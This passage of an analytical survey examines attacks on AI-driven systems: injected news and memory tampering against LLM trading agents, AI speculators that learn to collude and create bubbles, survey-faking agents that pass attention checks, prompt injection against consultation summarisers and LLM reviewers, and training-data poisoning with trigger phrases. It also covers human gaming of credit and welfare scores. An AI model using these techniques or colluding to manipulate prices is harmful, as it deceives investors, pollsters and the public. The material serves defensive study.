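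In another test, the attacker replaced the service that supplied the agent's prices and news. The false service worked normally until a set date, then reported a crash and a quick recovery. The agent bought heavily during the invented crash on 22 October and sold everything during the invented recovery the next day. This looks like biasing, but one episode can't establish how reliably the attack would work. The false-news test is evidence of spoiling, because it measured returns, risk and how concentrated the holdings were, but not whether the agent made trades that an attacker had chosen. Wang and Saxena's experiment is more informative about whether an attacker can choose an agent's trades, because they named an intended action for each false report and counted how often the agent took it.

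Yan and colleagues also designed attacks on the agent's instructions, its record of past trades and its information about its own account. They found that a small change to one part could spread through later decisions and lead both kinds of agent to make extreme bets and lose heavily. Most of these attacks require access to the owner's system. An attacker with that access could often place trades directly, so tampering with the agent's memory would mainly help them hide what they had done.

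Some systems divide work among several agents. *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems* tests one with an analyst, a researcher, a trader and a risk manager on six large technology stocks. The analyst received poisoned data and hidden instructions, the researcher faced a persuasive opponent, and other attacks tried to change the trader's objective and get the risk manager to ignore its limits. All four roles were vulnerable, and text-based attacks could spread from one agent to the next.

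That last finding weakens the case for relying on a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes, because a risk manager that reads only the analyst's summary has no independent evidence that the news is false. The result shows that decisions can go wrong, which is spoiling. Showing more would require counting how often the system made the trades the attacker chose. Studies are also hard to compare because their agents differ so much. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of weaknesses in such systems, covers 15 published designs, from single analysts to platforms that combine several models.

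### AI speculators in a simulated market

In a simulated market, the traders' orders set the price, so researchers can watch one trader move it and another respond. A backtest can't show this because it replays historical prices. The results of a simulation can depend heavily on how the traders are designed. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that in a simulated market of language models, changing the models' instructions changed the size of price bubbles.

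*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes simulations by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which AI programs are the manipulators. The programs use Q-learning. Each keeps a table with an estimated payoff for every action in every situation, usually picks the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tests another. It then moves that action's estimate part of the way toward the result. If the estimate is 10, the result is 20 and the program gives new results a weight of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11.

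In a first set of simulations, several of these programs received private information about what an asset was worth. A trader who buys a lot on good news pushes up the price for the others, so the group earns more if everyone holds back. The programs learned to do this without communicating. When prices contained little random noise, they relied on a kind of threat. If the price moved past a certain point, which suggested that someone was trading too much, the others began to trade aggressively too. When there was a lot of noise, the programs stopped trying aggressive trades after a few had gone badly by chance. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity".

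Colluding by holding back doesn't trick anyone into a trade. To study that kind of deception, Dou, Goldstein and Ji used programs that can also plan, meaning they anticipate how an action now will affect later opportunities. The researchers also added trend followers, who buy when the price has risen and sell when it has fallen. When the asset's true value rose, the planning programs together bought enough to push the price well above that value. The trend followers bought too, and the programs gradually sold to them as the price came back down.

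Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, explains why creating a bubble together is harder than ordinary collusion. Once the price is far too high, each speculator would like to sell before the others, which would burst the bubble early. If no bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing whoever failed to help. The programs overcame both problems with more elaborate versions of the price threat, again without communicating. They settled on this strategy when trend following was strong, which makes sense because they need trend followers to sell to.

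The speculators profit by moving the trend followers' trades in a predictable direction, so this is at least biasing. It is the only one of these experiments whose results include a manipulator's trading profit. Goldstein illustrates the typical price path but doesn't report how often a single attempt succeeds, so there isn't enough evidence to call it control.

The trend followers in the model don't have to be machines, but an AI agent instructed to follow trends, such as the one Wang and Saxena built, would be an ideal victim. Its data would be accurate and its model would work as intended, so none of the filters or detectors in the earlier experiments would protect it.

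Goldstein argues that such results should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because a program can't react to being in an experiment. That is a good reason to expect the same program to learn in the same way, but what it learns depends on the other traders, whom the researchers chose. Real trend followers may give up after losing money a few times, and other investors may have enough capital to bet against a bubble before it grows. Goldstein acknowledges that nobody has data on which traders in real markets use which algorithms, so it is hard to tell how closely the simulation matches those markets.

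### From a fooled model to a profit

A speculator who wants to profit from an attack on a trading model needs the victim's orders to move the price. Backtests leave out this effect, which is reasonable for a small victim. A $1 million portfolio spread over ten of the largest US companies has almost no effect on their prices, so nobody could make much by trading ahead of it. The attacker would need a very large victim, many small ones that react alike, or shares that few people trade.

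Even then, his profit could be small. Suppose he spends $1 million on 10,000 shares at $100 each and then fools several trading programs into buying, which raises the price by 5 cents. He gains $500. If buying and selling costs him 3 cents a share, or $300 in total, he keeps $200. But if the programs buy only 60% of the time and the price otherwise stays the same, his expected gain before costs falls to $300, and he only breaks even on average.

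When Goldblum and colleagues add false orders to a historical order book, their simulation calculates when those orders would be filled but leaves everyone else's orders as they were in 2019. In a live market, other trading programs might respond within milliseconds, and their responses would change the data the victim receives. A sequence of orders prepared in advance could then fail or push the price against the attacker.

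The attackers in these experiments also did not have to get past a working firm's defences, since the researchers usually tested one safeguard at a time, or none. A real trading firm may combine several data sources with limits on each position and a person who can stop trading. But a real attacker can learn from failure and try again, whereas Rizvani and colleagues allowed theirs a single day. The experiments may therefore overstate how well a single attempt would work and understate what a patient attacker could achieve.

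Outside the laboratory, repeating a fixed attack also risks detection. Nehemya and colleagues found their pattern hard to detect from prices alone, but an exchange can also see which account placed each order. If a trader uses the same sequence of orders each time to fool a model, investigators can search for that sequence in the exchange's records.

Legal risk can easily outweigh the other costs. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that their first attack cost less than $1 on average, not counting fees, because few of the false orders were filled and prices were as likely to rise as to fall. If each attempt carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 million penalty, the expected penalty would be $10, more than ten times the trading cost. The attacker would also have to repeat the attack many times to earn a worthwhile sum, each time giving investigators more evidence that he never meant to trade.

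## Experiments on systems that inform public decisions

Most experiments on attacks against opinion polls, public consultations and chatbots that answer political questions test whether the attack changes the output, but not whether the changed output would affect what readers think or do. Researchers can measure an attack on a trading program by the money the program loses, but they have no similar measure for attacks on these systems.

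### False respondents in opinion polls

Many polls question people who have signed up online to answer surveys for small payments. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) introduces an AI agent that answers such surveys while posing as a person. The agent first draws a random age, sex, race, education, income, home state and party. OpenAI's o4-mini language model then answers each question to fit this persona and its own earlier answers. A separate part of the agent enters the answers, imitating human mouse movements, reading times and typing errors.

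Pollsters use attention checks, questions with an obvious right answer, to screen out careless people and simple bots. Westwood gave the agent 20 such questions 300 times each, and it passed 99.8% of the time, with 10 errors in 6,000 attempts. Some researchers also set tasks that are easy for an AI but too hard for most people, such as writing code in an old programming language. The agent declined 97.7% of these. To save time, Westwood collected the answers without running the part of the agent that types and moves the mouse, so the test didn't measure whether a survey company could spot the agent by how it types.

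A short instruction was enough to change which candidate the agent chose. Originally, 38.3% of the personas chose the Republican in the 2028 presidential election. That share rose to 97.3% when Westwood told the agent to favour Republicans, and fell to 1% when he told it to favour Democrats. The personas still reported about the same mix of party loyalties, so a pollster who checked the balance of Democrats and Republicans would see nothing unusual.

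Westwood then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents each. He calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses would have changed which candidate was ahead, and that 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

To see why so few are enough, suppose a poll of 1,600 people has candidate A at 49% and candidate B at 48%. Someone then adds false responses that all favour B.

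| False responses | For A | For B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 784 | 768 | A leads by 1.0 point |
| 17 | 784 | 785 | B leads by one response |
| 56 | 784 | 824 | B leads by 2.4 points |
| 96 | 784 | 864 | B leads by 4.7 points |

Pollsters usually publish the margin of error for a single candidate's share, which is about 2.4 points here, and 56 false responses are just enough to exceed it. The margin for the gap between two candidates is nearly twice as large, and exceeding it takes about 96 false responses.

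Westwood's calculation starts from finished polls, but an attacker has to act before knowing the result. If A is truly one point ahead among all voters, chance alone will put B ahead in about 34% of honest polls of this size. Adding 17 false responses raises that only to about 51%. To be 95% sure of putting B ahead, the attacker would need about 81, several times as many. Westwood changed a model's answers but did not add false responses to a real poll, so the effect on polls is calculated rather than observed.

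### Getting into a survey panel

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying in a managed panel, where the company tracks each member's identity, devices and behaviour over time. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. Their objection is still a good one, and Westwood notes that an attacker would need accounts and that the panel would have to select those accounts for the poll.

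Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents on seven platforms. They first tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people they met in person, and kept the five that agents often failed and people almost never did. Of the people they met in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 20% on the Qualtrics panel and 41% on a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of the online respondents who failed may have been people who pasted in text from a chatbot.

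The tests caught every agent that ran without human help on an improved version of Westwood's instructions, and all six agents built by experts who had not seen the survey. Another expert, who knew the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that passed every test it attempted. This agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

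Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent is too slow and costly to make money from surveys. That should deter fraudsters who want the payment, but it is less likely to deter a political attacker who wants to change a poll's result. At $6.23 each, the 81 responses in the example would cost about $505, which is very little for a campaign or a foreign government. Getting 81 accounts into the right poll would be much harder than paying for the responses.

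Suspected AI responses changed one real survey result. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI, and the average rating was 2.33 on the Mechanical Turk service but 0.86 among people they had met. When they removed the suspected AI responses, which had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22. People who use AI to fill in surveys may sincerely think it is ethical, so this change isn't evidence of manipulation.

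Estimates of the problem's size vary with the detection method and the platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies but around 16% of 400 from a thirteenth. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) compares trap questions, automated screening and matching respondents to a voter file, and finds no easy fix. Westwood thinks polls that pick home addresses at random are probably immune, because an agent can't volunteer for them.

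A manipulator can also invent an entire poll without surveying anyone. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) reports that an unknown firm did this in two prominent US races, and that the made-up results quickly entered the political debate before the firm confessed.

### Summaries of what citizens think

A language model can read many people's opinions on a policy and write a statement meant to reflect the group. Because the system accepts text from everybody, any contributor can try prompt injection. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño and colleagues (2026) tested this with opinions that people in the UK wrote in 2023 on questions such as the minimum wage and climate change. They took groups of three to six opinions, replaced one opinion in each group with an injected text, and had a model write the group's statement. They then checked whether the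 statement still agreed with the policy, disagreed or was ambiguous.

The experiments covered seven fairly small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-4.1 Nano. The results include only groups whose majority the model had reflected correctly before the attack.

| Statement before the attack | Aim of the attack | Share that moved to the attacker's side |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Support the policy | 79.2% |
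| Against | Support the policy | 58% |
| Ambiguous | Oppose the policy | 49.2% |
| In favour | Oppose the policy | 35.3% |

This is biasing, and attacks supporting the policy succeeded more than half the time, which is close to control of the model's output. But for evenly divided groups, the output might have shifted partly for a legitimate reason, because the balance of opinion had changed. If two people favour a policy and two oppose it, replacing one opponent with a supporter creates a majority of three to one. Comparing each injected text with a sincere opinion on the same side would separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the changed balance.

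Direct orders to the summariser were among the most effective attacks, while emotional appeals, fake experts and false statistics were less effective. The opposite was true of Wang and Saxena's trading agent, perhaps because a false statistic in a consultation is only one participant's opinion among several. A defence that works for a trading agent may therefore protect a summariser poorly.

Gudiño and colleagues built a defence for Llama 3.1 8B in three stages:

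1. A separate model looks for injected text and deletes any opinion that contains it.
2. Other software reduces each remaining opinion to a position and a list of reasons.
3. Llama, after extra training, counts the positions before it writes the statement.

The detector flagged 99.31% of injected texts and no genuine opinions. With the whole defence in place, statements matched the majority opinion in more than 70% of cases, and more than 75% of ambiguous statements stayed ambiguous. Some errors remained. For example, 27% to 29% of statements that had opposed a policy became ambiguous. The researchers expect that attackers who know the detector could write text that evades it.

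Gudiño and colleagues matched each question to party manifestos and found that, in nearly all the models, attacks favouring right-wing unionist parties worked better than those favouring left-wing pro-independence parties.

A model can also treat parties differently without being attacked. In another experiment in Gudiño's thesis, AI agents stood in for members of the Swiss parliament and rated party press releases. Ratings based on the members' past records matched ratings based on their recent speeches fairly well for the Social Democrats (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly for the right-wing Swiss People's Party (0.22). An official might be able to help one side just by choosing a tool whose errors favor it.

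None of these tests showed the altered statements to the citizens they were supposed to represent. In the 2023 experiment, participants preferred AI-written statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, so some might accept a distorted one. Others would probably notice that it misstated the views of a group they had just argued with.

### Scoring papers, grants and bids

Governments may use a language model to score grant applications or bids for contracts, as Albania plans to do. Each applicant writes the document that the model will judge. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) identifies this as an obvious opening for prompt injection. The paper proposes converting every application to a standard form and recording suspected attempts as part of the assessment. The attack rates come instead from scientific peer review, where an author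 wants a model to recommend a paper for publication.

The highest reported success rates are alarming, but they are the best results from many combinations of attack and model, and an author with one submission can't expect to hit on the best combination. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek, on 200 papers, and hidden text reversed up to 86% of decisions in open-source models. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) reports success rates of up to 80% against proprietary models. If attacks turned rejections into acceptances this reliably in general, they would count as control, because the attacker chooses the result.

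The success rate of injection also varies widely for a single model. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), injection raised GPT-4o-mini's scores for 96% of low-rated papers from one conference, but only 26% from another. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that two AI review systems changed their scores only mildly under at least one method of scoring, while a third detected the manipulation in 8 of 50 papers and usually treated it as a serious ethical violation. Even a 16% chance of detection might deter an applicant who risks disqualification.

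Some manipulations that appear to succeed may have had no effect. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested the kind of hidden request found in real papers. GPT-4o gave those papers very good reviews with or without the request, so an author who saw only the final review would have wrongly concluded that the request worked.

Defences look more effective when they are tested against attacks that don't adapt to them. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* presents a detector that compares pieces of a paper with known attacks and raised no false alarms. But *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (2025) summarises a study in which Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 well-known defences with methods that adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, including some whose inventors had reported almost no successful attacks.

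Insiders have an even better opportunity to manipulate an LLM judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews a comparison across five models in which changing the judge's instructions worked 15 percentage points more often, on average, than planting text in the document under review. A bidder can only plant text, but an official who writes the scoring instructions can use either method and might pass off a biased instruction as a policy choice.

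### Flooding a consultation with copies

Someone who can't fool a summariser with one comment can submit thousands. Organised campaigns already do this openly, usually by giving supporters a letter to copy. *DOCKET* (2026) groups similar texts in a collection of 10.79 million comments on proposed US federal rules and finds 424 groups with at least 1,000 copies each. Together, these groups make up 20.3% of all the comments.

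The usual defence is to count each group of copies once. *When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of how language models analyse public comments, did this with a set of 1,260 comments, 475 of which were close copies of nine letters. Removing copies takes away the advantage of volume, but it can also change which side seems to have more support. Suppose 600 people oppose a rule and 400 support it, and 500 of the opponents signed the same letter. Counting that letter once leaves 101 against and 400 in favour. If the 500 signers are real people, this count badly misrepresents public opinion.

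Varying the wording defeats this defence. *DOCKET* notes that campaigns now use software that reorders sentences and swaps in synonyms, and that its method counts the results as separate comments. It also does not try to identify comments written by AI.

Experiments on this kind of flooding are much rarer than experiments on injection. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes tests that add near-copies and paraphrases to a discussion and measure whether the system still credits ideas to the right people. These tests would check for spoiling, which makes the record unreliable. A test for biasing would have to vary the number of false comments and measure how far the summary moved toward them. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) collects apparent real-world cases, but its data can't show how common flooding is.

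### Planting material in a chatbot's training data

Developers train chatbots on text from the public web, so an attacker can try to influence a model's answers by publishing text there. The number of poisoned samples, or malicious training texts, that an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would become impractical for larger models.

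Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears, and then produces gibberish. One hundred documents were not enough to poison the models, but 250 worked at every size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

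This is spoiling, because it makes the answer useless but doesn't favour anyone. A political attacker might want a chatbot to give useless answers whenever someone mentions a particular candidate. That would probably take more than 250 documents, because the candidate's name also appears in many ordinary documents, which teach the model to respond to it normally.

Souly and colleagues also trained a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. This lets an attacker choose the language of the answer, but not its content. The trigger nearly always worked at first, then slowly became less effective as the model trained on more clean text.

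Planting a chosen opinion is harder, at least in models that have been further trained to act as assistants. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models prefer one company to another, such as Boeing to Airbus. They measured how often a model rated a sentence favouring the attacker's chosen company as more likely than the same sentence with the names swapped. The table gives the increase in that rate, in percentage points, when poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data.

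| Parameters | Before assistant training | After assistant training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The first column shows clear biasing. However, assistant training removed most of the effect in the larger models, and the chatbots that voters use are much larger still. The test also compared the probabilities a model assigned to sentences, so a user might not notice any difference in its answers.

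Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text would reach a training set if an attacker posted it in comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of web pages. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived when pages were converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages would have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

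The figure of 250 in that calculation comes from Souly and colleagues, whose documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words). The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words. It is unclear whether 250 texts that short would have the same effect, and creating a lasting preference may take many more texts than creating a simple trigger.

Attackers may do better with the smaller data sets that developers use to adjust a finished model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used such data to plant favourable views of targets including Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom in several models, among them GPT-4.1. In these experiments, success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples. *ToxScreen* (2026), which tests ways to detect poisoning, includes an attack that makes a model negative about one named person and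 leaves its other answers normal. Developers would have little reason to check the model's answers about that person unless they already suspected a problem. But these attacks require access to a developer's data or to one of its suppliers, and getting that access is much harder than finding a place to post comments.

### From a changed answer to a changed vote or policy

Chatbots can influence people when their operators want them to. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* describes experiments in which chatbots swayed voters by offering many factual claims. One of the researchers, David Rand, said misleading claims were not more persuasive than true ones, although models began making things up when pushed for more facts. Other work cited by Gudiño and colleagues found that chatbots offering voting advice taught young people a lot about the parties' positions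 but only modestly changed how they intended to vote. None of these studies used a poisoned chatbot, and a model whose preference shifts it by two or three points would presumably influence people less than one told to persuade.

Researchers can trace an attack's effects further in finance than in politics. Rizvani and colleagues tested whether altered headlines lowered a trading system's return, and found that some did not. The political experiments have no equivalent test, because no formula determines how a summary of public comments affects a regulation. Officials may read the original comments, listen to lobbyists or ignore the consultation.

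If an agency funds every grant application or bid above a certain score, researchers could rerun a past funding round with altered applications and count how many winners change. For consultations, they could randomly give officials either an honest summary or a manipulated one and compare the policies the two groups recommend.

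## Field studies of people gaming credit and welfare scores

Hennessy and Goodhart's corrections work only if the lender knows what manipulation costs its borrowers. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured those costs by paying people to manipulate. They built a smartphone app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, including calls, texts, battery charging and location, and paid its users every week. In Nairobi, 1,557 adults installed it.

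The app imitated digital credit, in which a lender's software predicts from an applicant's phone use whether they will repay a loan. At the time, about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Some borrowers were already gaming the lenders. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had spent several months studying one lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, worked out its rules and taken $30,000 in a day. The fraudster seems to have controlled the lender's decisions, but we can't tell from one success how often such schemes fail. Financial regulations prevented Björkegren and colleagues from making real loans, so their app predicted other things, such as income, and paid people according to the prediction.

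### What it costs to change a habit

In some weeks participants got a flat payment whatever they did, and the researchers recorded their normal behaviour. In other weeks the app offered each person a randomly chosen rate for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every call they received. A few offers deducted money instead.

With the quadratic costs from the example of Ana and Ben, a payment of β per unit changes behaviour by β/c, so the researchers could estimate c from how strongly people responded. The last two columns of the table follow from their estimates.

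| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra per week if each one earns 1 cent | Cost to the person of ten extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 | 2 cents |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 | 2 cents |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 | 24 cents |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 | 56 cents |
| Getting texts from more people | 6.04 | 0.2 | $3.02 |

Complicated measures, such as how much someone's texting varied from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts. Paying people for one behaviour sometimes changed another. For example, people who were paid for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to ring them.

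These results support some of the theory's assumptions and undermine others. People's responses grew roughly in proportion to the payment, as quadratic costs imply, though they reacted less to deductions. But the cost varied between people. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found a given change about twice as easy as someone at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced found it only 9% easier, on average, than others did, so a lender could not identify most of the people who were good at gaming by asking about their skills.

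A lender may be able to get rough estimates without an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, mostly online workers in the US, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). Even so, in a simulation of the income prediction, a rule based on the guesses lost much less accuracy to gaming than a standard rule. For predicting intelligence, the guesses made almost no difference.

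### A rule that expects gaming

A standard method fits its weights to people's normal behaviour. The "strategy-robust" method that Björkegren and colleagues developed, like the general one that Hennessy and Goodhart suggest, looks for the weights that will fit best after people have responded to them. With a single feature, it picks a constant α and a weight β to minimise the average, across people, of

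(yᵢ − α − β(xᵢ + β/cᵢ))²

Here yᵢ is the right decision for person i, xᵢ is that person's normal behaviour, and cᵢ is their manipulation cost. The term β/cᵢ is the change in behaviour that the rule will cause. Without that term, the formula is ordinary least squares. With several features, the bracket subtracts a term of the form β(xᵢ + β/cᵢ) for each feature, and the method squares the result once per person. A lender using the rule can't see each new applicant's cᵢ, so the method averages over the range of costs in the training group.

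The standard rule for predicting income added 0.625 cents to the payment for each call a person made and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text they sent. The robust rule added slightly less per call, 0.542 cents, and subtracted only 0.107 cents per text. It also ignored texts received and deducted a small amount for evening texts, which are harder to change.

Simpler remedies did worse than the robust rule in simulations based on the measured difficulty of gaming each feature. Dropping the features that were easiest to game also threw away useful information. Retraining a standard rule after each round of gaming brought it close to the robust rule after about four rounds, but its performance then declined. For predicting intelligence, it ended up worse than if it had never been retrained.

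### The cost of publishing the rule

In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classed them as a particular type, such as a high earner or an intelligent person. Some participants learned only what the app was trying to predict. Others also saw the exact rule and a calculator that worked out their payment for any number of calls or texts. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) in the payments, averaged over all the types.

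| | Rule kept secret | Rule published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. A lender that switched to the robust rule and published it would have an error 9.3% higher than with the secret standard rule, and about 11% higher than with a secret robust rule. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), put the 9.3% figure at about 8%, a difference well within the margin of error.

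People who did not know the rule were bad at guessing it. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% among people who saw it. Few of the changes were statistically significant, so this is evidence that any bias was weak. The results also suggest that keeping the rule secret works for a while, although participants had only a week to respond to each offer, while the fraudster with the SIM cards had months.

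The benefit of the robust rule may be smaller in ordinary use. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) cautions in its online appendix that the team chose what to predict partly by looking for cases where the two methods gave different rules, and that these cases may not be typical. For income alone, the error was $3.48 with the published robust rule and $3.68 with the published standard rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence in this group, so even a secret rule could hardly do better than paying everyone the same amount.

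The rewards for gaming could be tiny. Given the estimated costs of changing behaviour, a typical person's best response to the published standard rule for income was to send about 11 fewer texts and make about one more call, which would add roughly 5 cents to a payment of about $3. Real digital loans were also small, averaging around $4.80, but a borrower who games the score can gain the whole loan. However, borrowers have to repay and may fear punishment if the lender catches them cheating, whereas participants in the experiment could keep the money, and the researchers had openly invited them to change their behaviour.

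Björkegren and colleagues' model was better at ranking the rules than at predicting the size of their errors. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the published standard rules, when the actual error was $4.64, but came close for the robust rules, predicting $4.02 against an actual $4.13. A lender might therefore be able to avoid the most easily gamed rules without measuring precisely how hard each behavior is to manipulate.

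### Colombia's poverty score

Manipulation of Colombia's poverty score was organised and involved far more money. Between 1994 and 2003, municipalities interviewed poorer households for a "Census of the Poor". A formula turned their answers about housing, utilities, education and family members into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance, and later other benefits. The formula was fixed, so no model was learning from the answers.

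In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in towns and cities. If people answered honestly, the number at each score should change gradually. From 1998, however, many more people scored just below the eligibility cut-off than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years. Sometime after July 1997, the central government had explained the scoring formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet.

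Camacho and Conover checked for innocent explanations. They calculated the scores for all of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump at 47, so the formula did not create one. Separate household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no reason to lie, showed no jump either. The 1999 recession is therefore unlikely to have pushed so many families just below the line.

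They also recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched, which means the manipulators had usually entered false answers and let the official software calculate the score, so an audit of the arithmetic alone would have missed this.

Other patterns in the records suggested that officials were involved. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others interviewed in the same municipality and month, and 97% of them fell below the cut-off. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them scored 31, and their records listed the same schooling, earnings, possessions, supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person. Separate lies by 45,000 people would not have produced identical scores. Some families also cheated on their own, and Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding their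 possessions or borrowing children.

Local politicians had a motive to manipulate the program because voters wanted its benefits. In the early years, many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews peaked around mayoral elections. Once officials knew the scoring formula, they could make people eligible. The published version of *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) describes the timing of the interviews as strategic and the later jump in scores as corrupt.

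The jump was larger where the previous mayoral election had been closer, but only in interviews from the six months before an election, not in earlier ones. Mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party or run for another office. The jump also tended to be smaller in places with more newspaper readers or many community organisations, though this evidence is weaker.

By a rough estimate, three million people had altered scores, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified. The cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget. This is strong evidence that officials could control who qualified, because an official who knew the formula could choose answers that guaranteed a passing score. It is less clear whether the officials gained enough votes to make this worthwhile, since Camacho and Conover did not measure how the new beneficiaries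 voted.

### What carries over to learned models

Replacing the formula with a learned model would have made the pamphlet less useful, but Colombian municipalities also had the software that calculated the scores, so officials could have entered different answers until they found a combination that passed. This is a simple black-box attack. If the agency then retrained the model on its own records, the false answers would become training data.

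The strategy-robust method would offer little protection against these officials. It relies on some features being harder to change than others. That is true for a family that would have to move house or leave school earlier to lower its score, but an official typing in the answers can falsify housing as easily as income. A lender that measured how hard each feature is for borrowers to change would have the same problem with a dishonest employee or loan broker.

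Looking for a jump in the number of people just below the cut-off works for learned scores too, if manipulators know the cut-off and aim just below it. If they don't know it, or it keeps moving, they have to aim lower to be safe. The 45,000 people with a score of 31 would not have created a jump at the cut-off of 47, and Camacho and Conover found them only by searching for repeated answers.

Colombia responded in 2003 with a new questionnaire, a secret formula and limits on interviews before elections in some municipalities. Individuals still gamed the new system, according to a later study cited by Camacho and Conover.

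Other field evidence mostly concerns simple rules. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report ownership by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer. In Chile, tighter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish helped vendors learn how the inspections worked and evade them better. A lender that tests new fraud checks on live applicants could teach fraudsters in the same way. Björkegren and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had deployed a manipulation-resistant machine-learning rule and tested it on people with a real reason to game it.

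### When gaming does harm

The gaming in Kenya wasted people's effort and sent money to the wrong people, because making extra phone calls does not make anyone richer. Björkegren and colleagues' model leaves out cases where changing the feature also changes the outcome, as when a student who studies to raise an exam score also learns something. A lender who applied the model to such a feature might reduce the weight on behaviour it should encourage.

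Some behaviour is hard to classify as gaming or real improvement. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed qualifying for a larger digital loan among their top five reasons for saving money in mobile accounts. A borrower who keeps the savings is probably a safer customer, because they can draw on them in a bad month, but one who withdraws the money as soon as the loan arrives has only improved the score.

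Gaming can make a score more accurate when the people it is meant to identify are better at gaming it. For example, if an employer looking for technical skills scores applicants on how they use their phones, and skilled people find it easier to change their scores, gaming helps the employer identify them. Björkegren and colleagues show in simulations that this can improve both standard and robust rules, but a lender would first have to know that creditworthy people are better at gaming the score.

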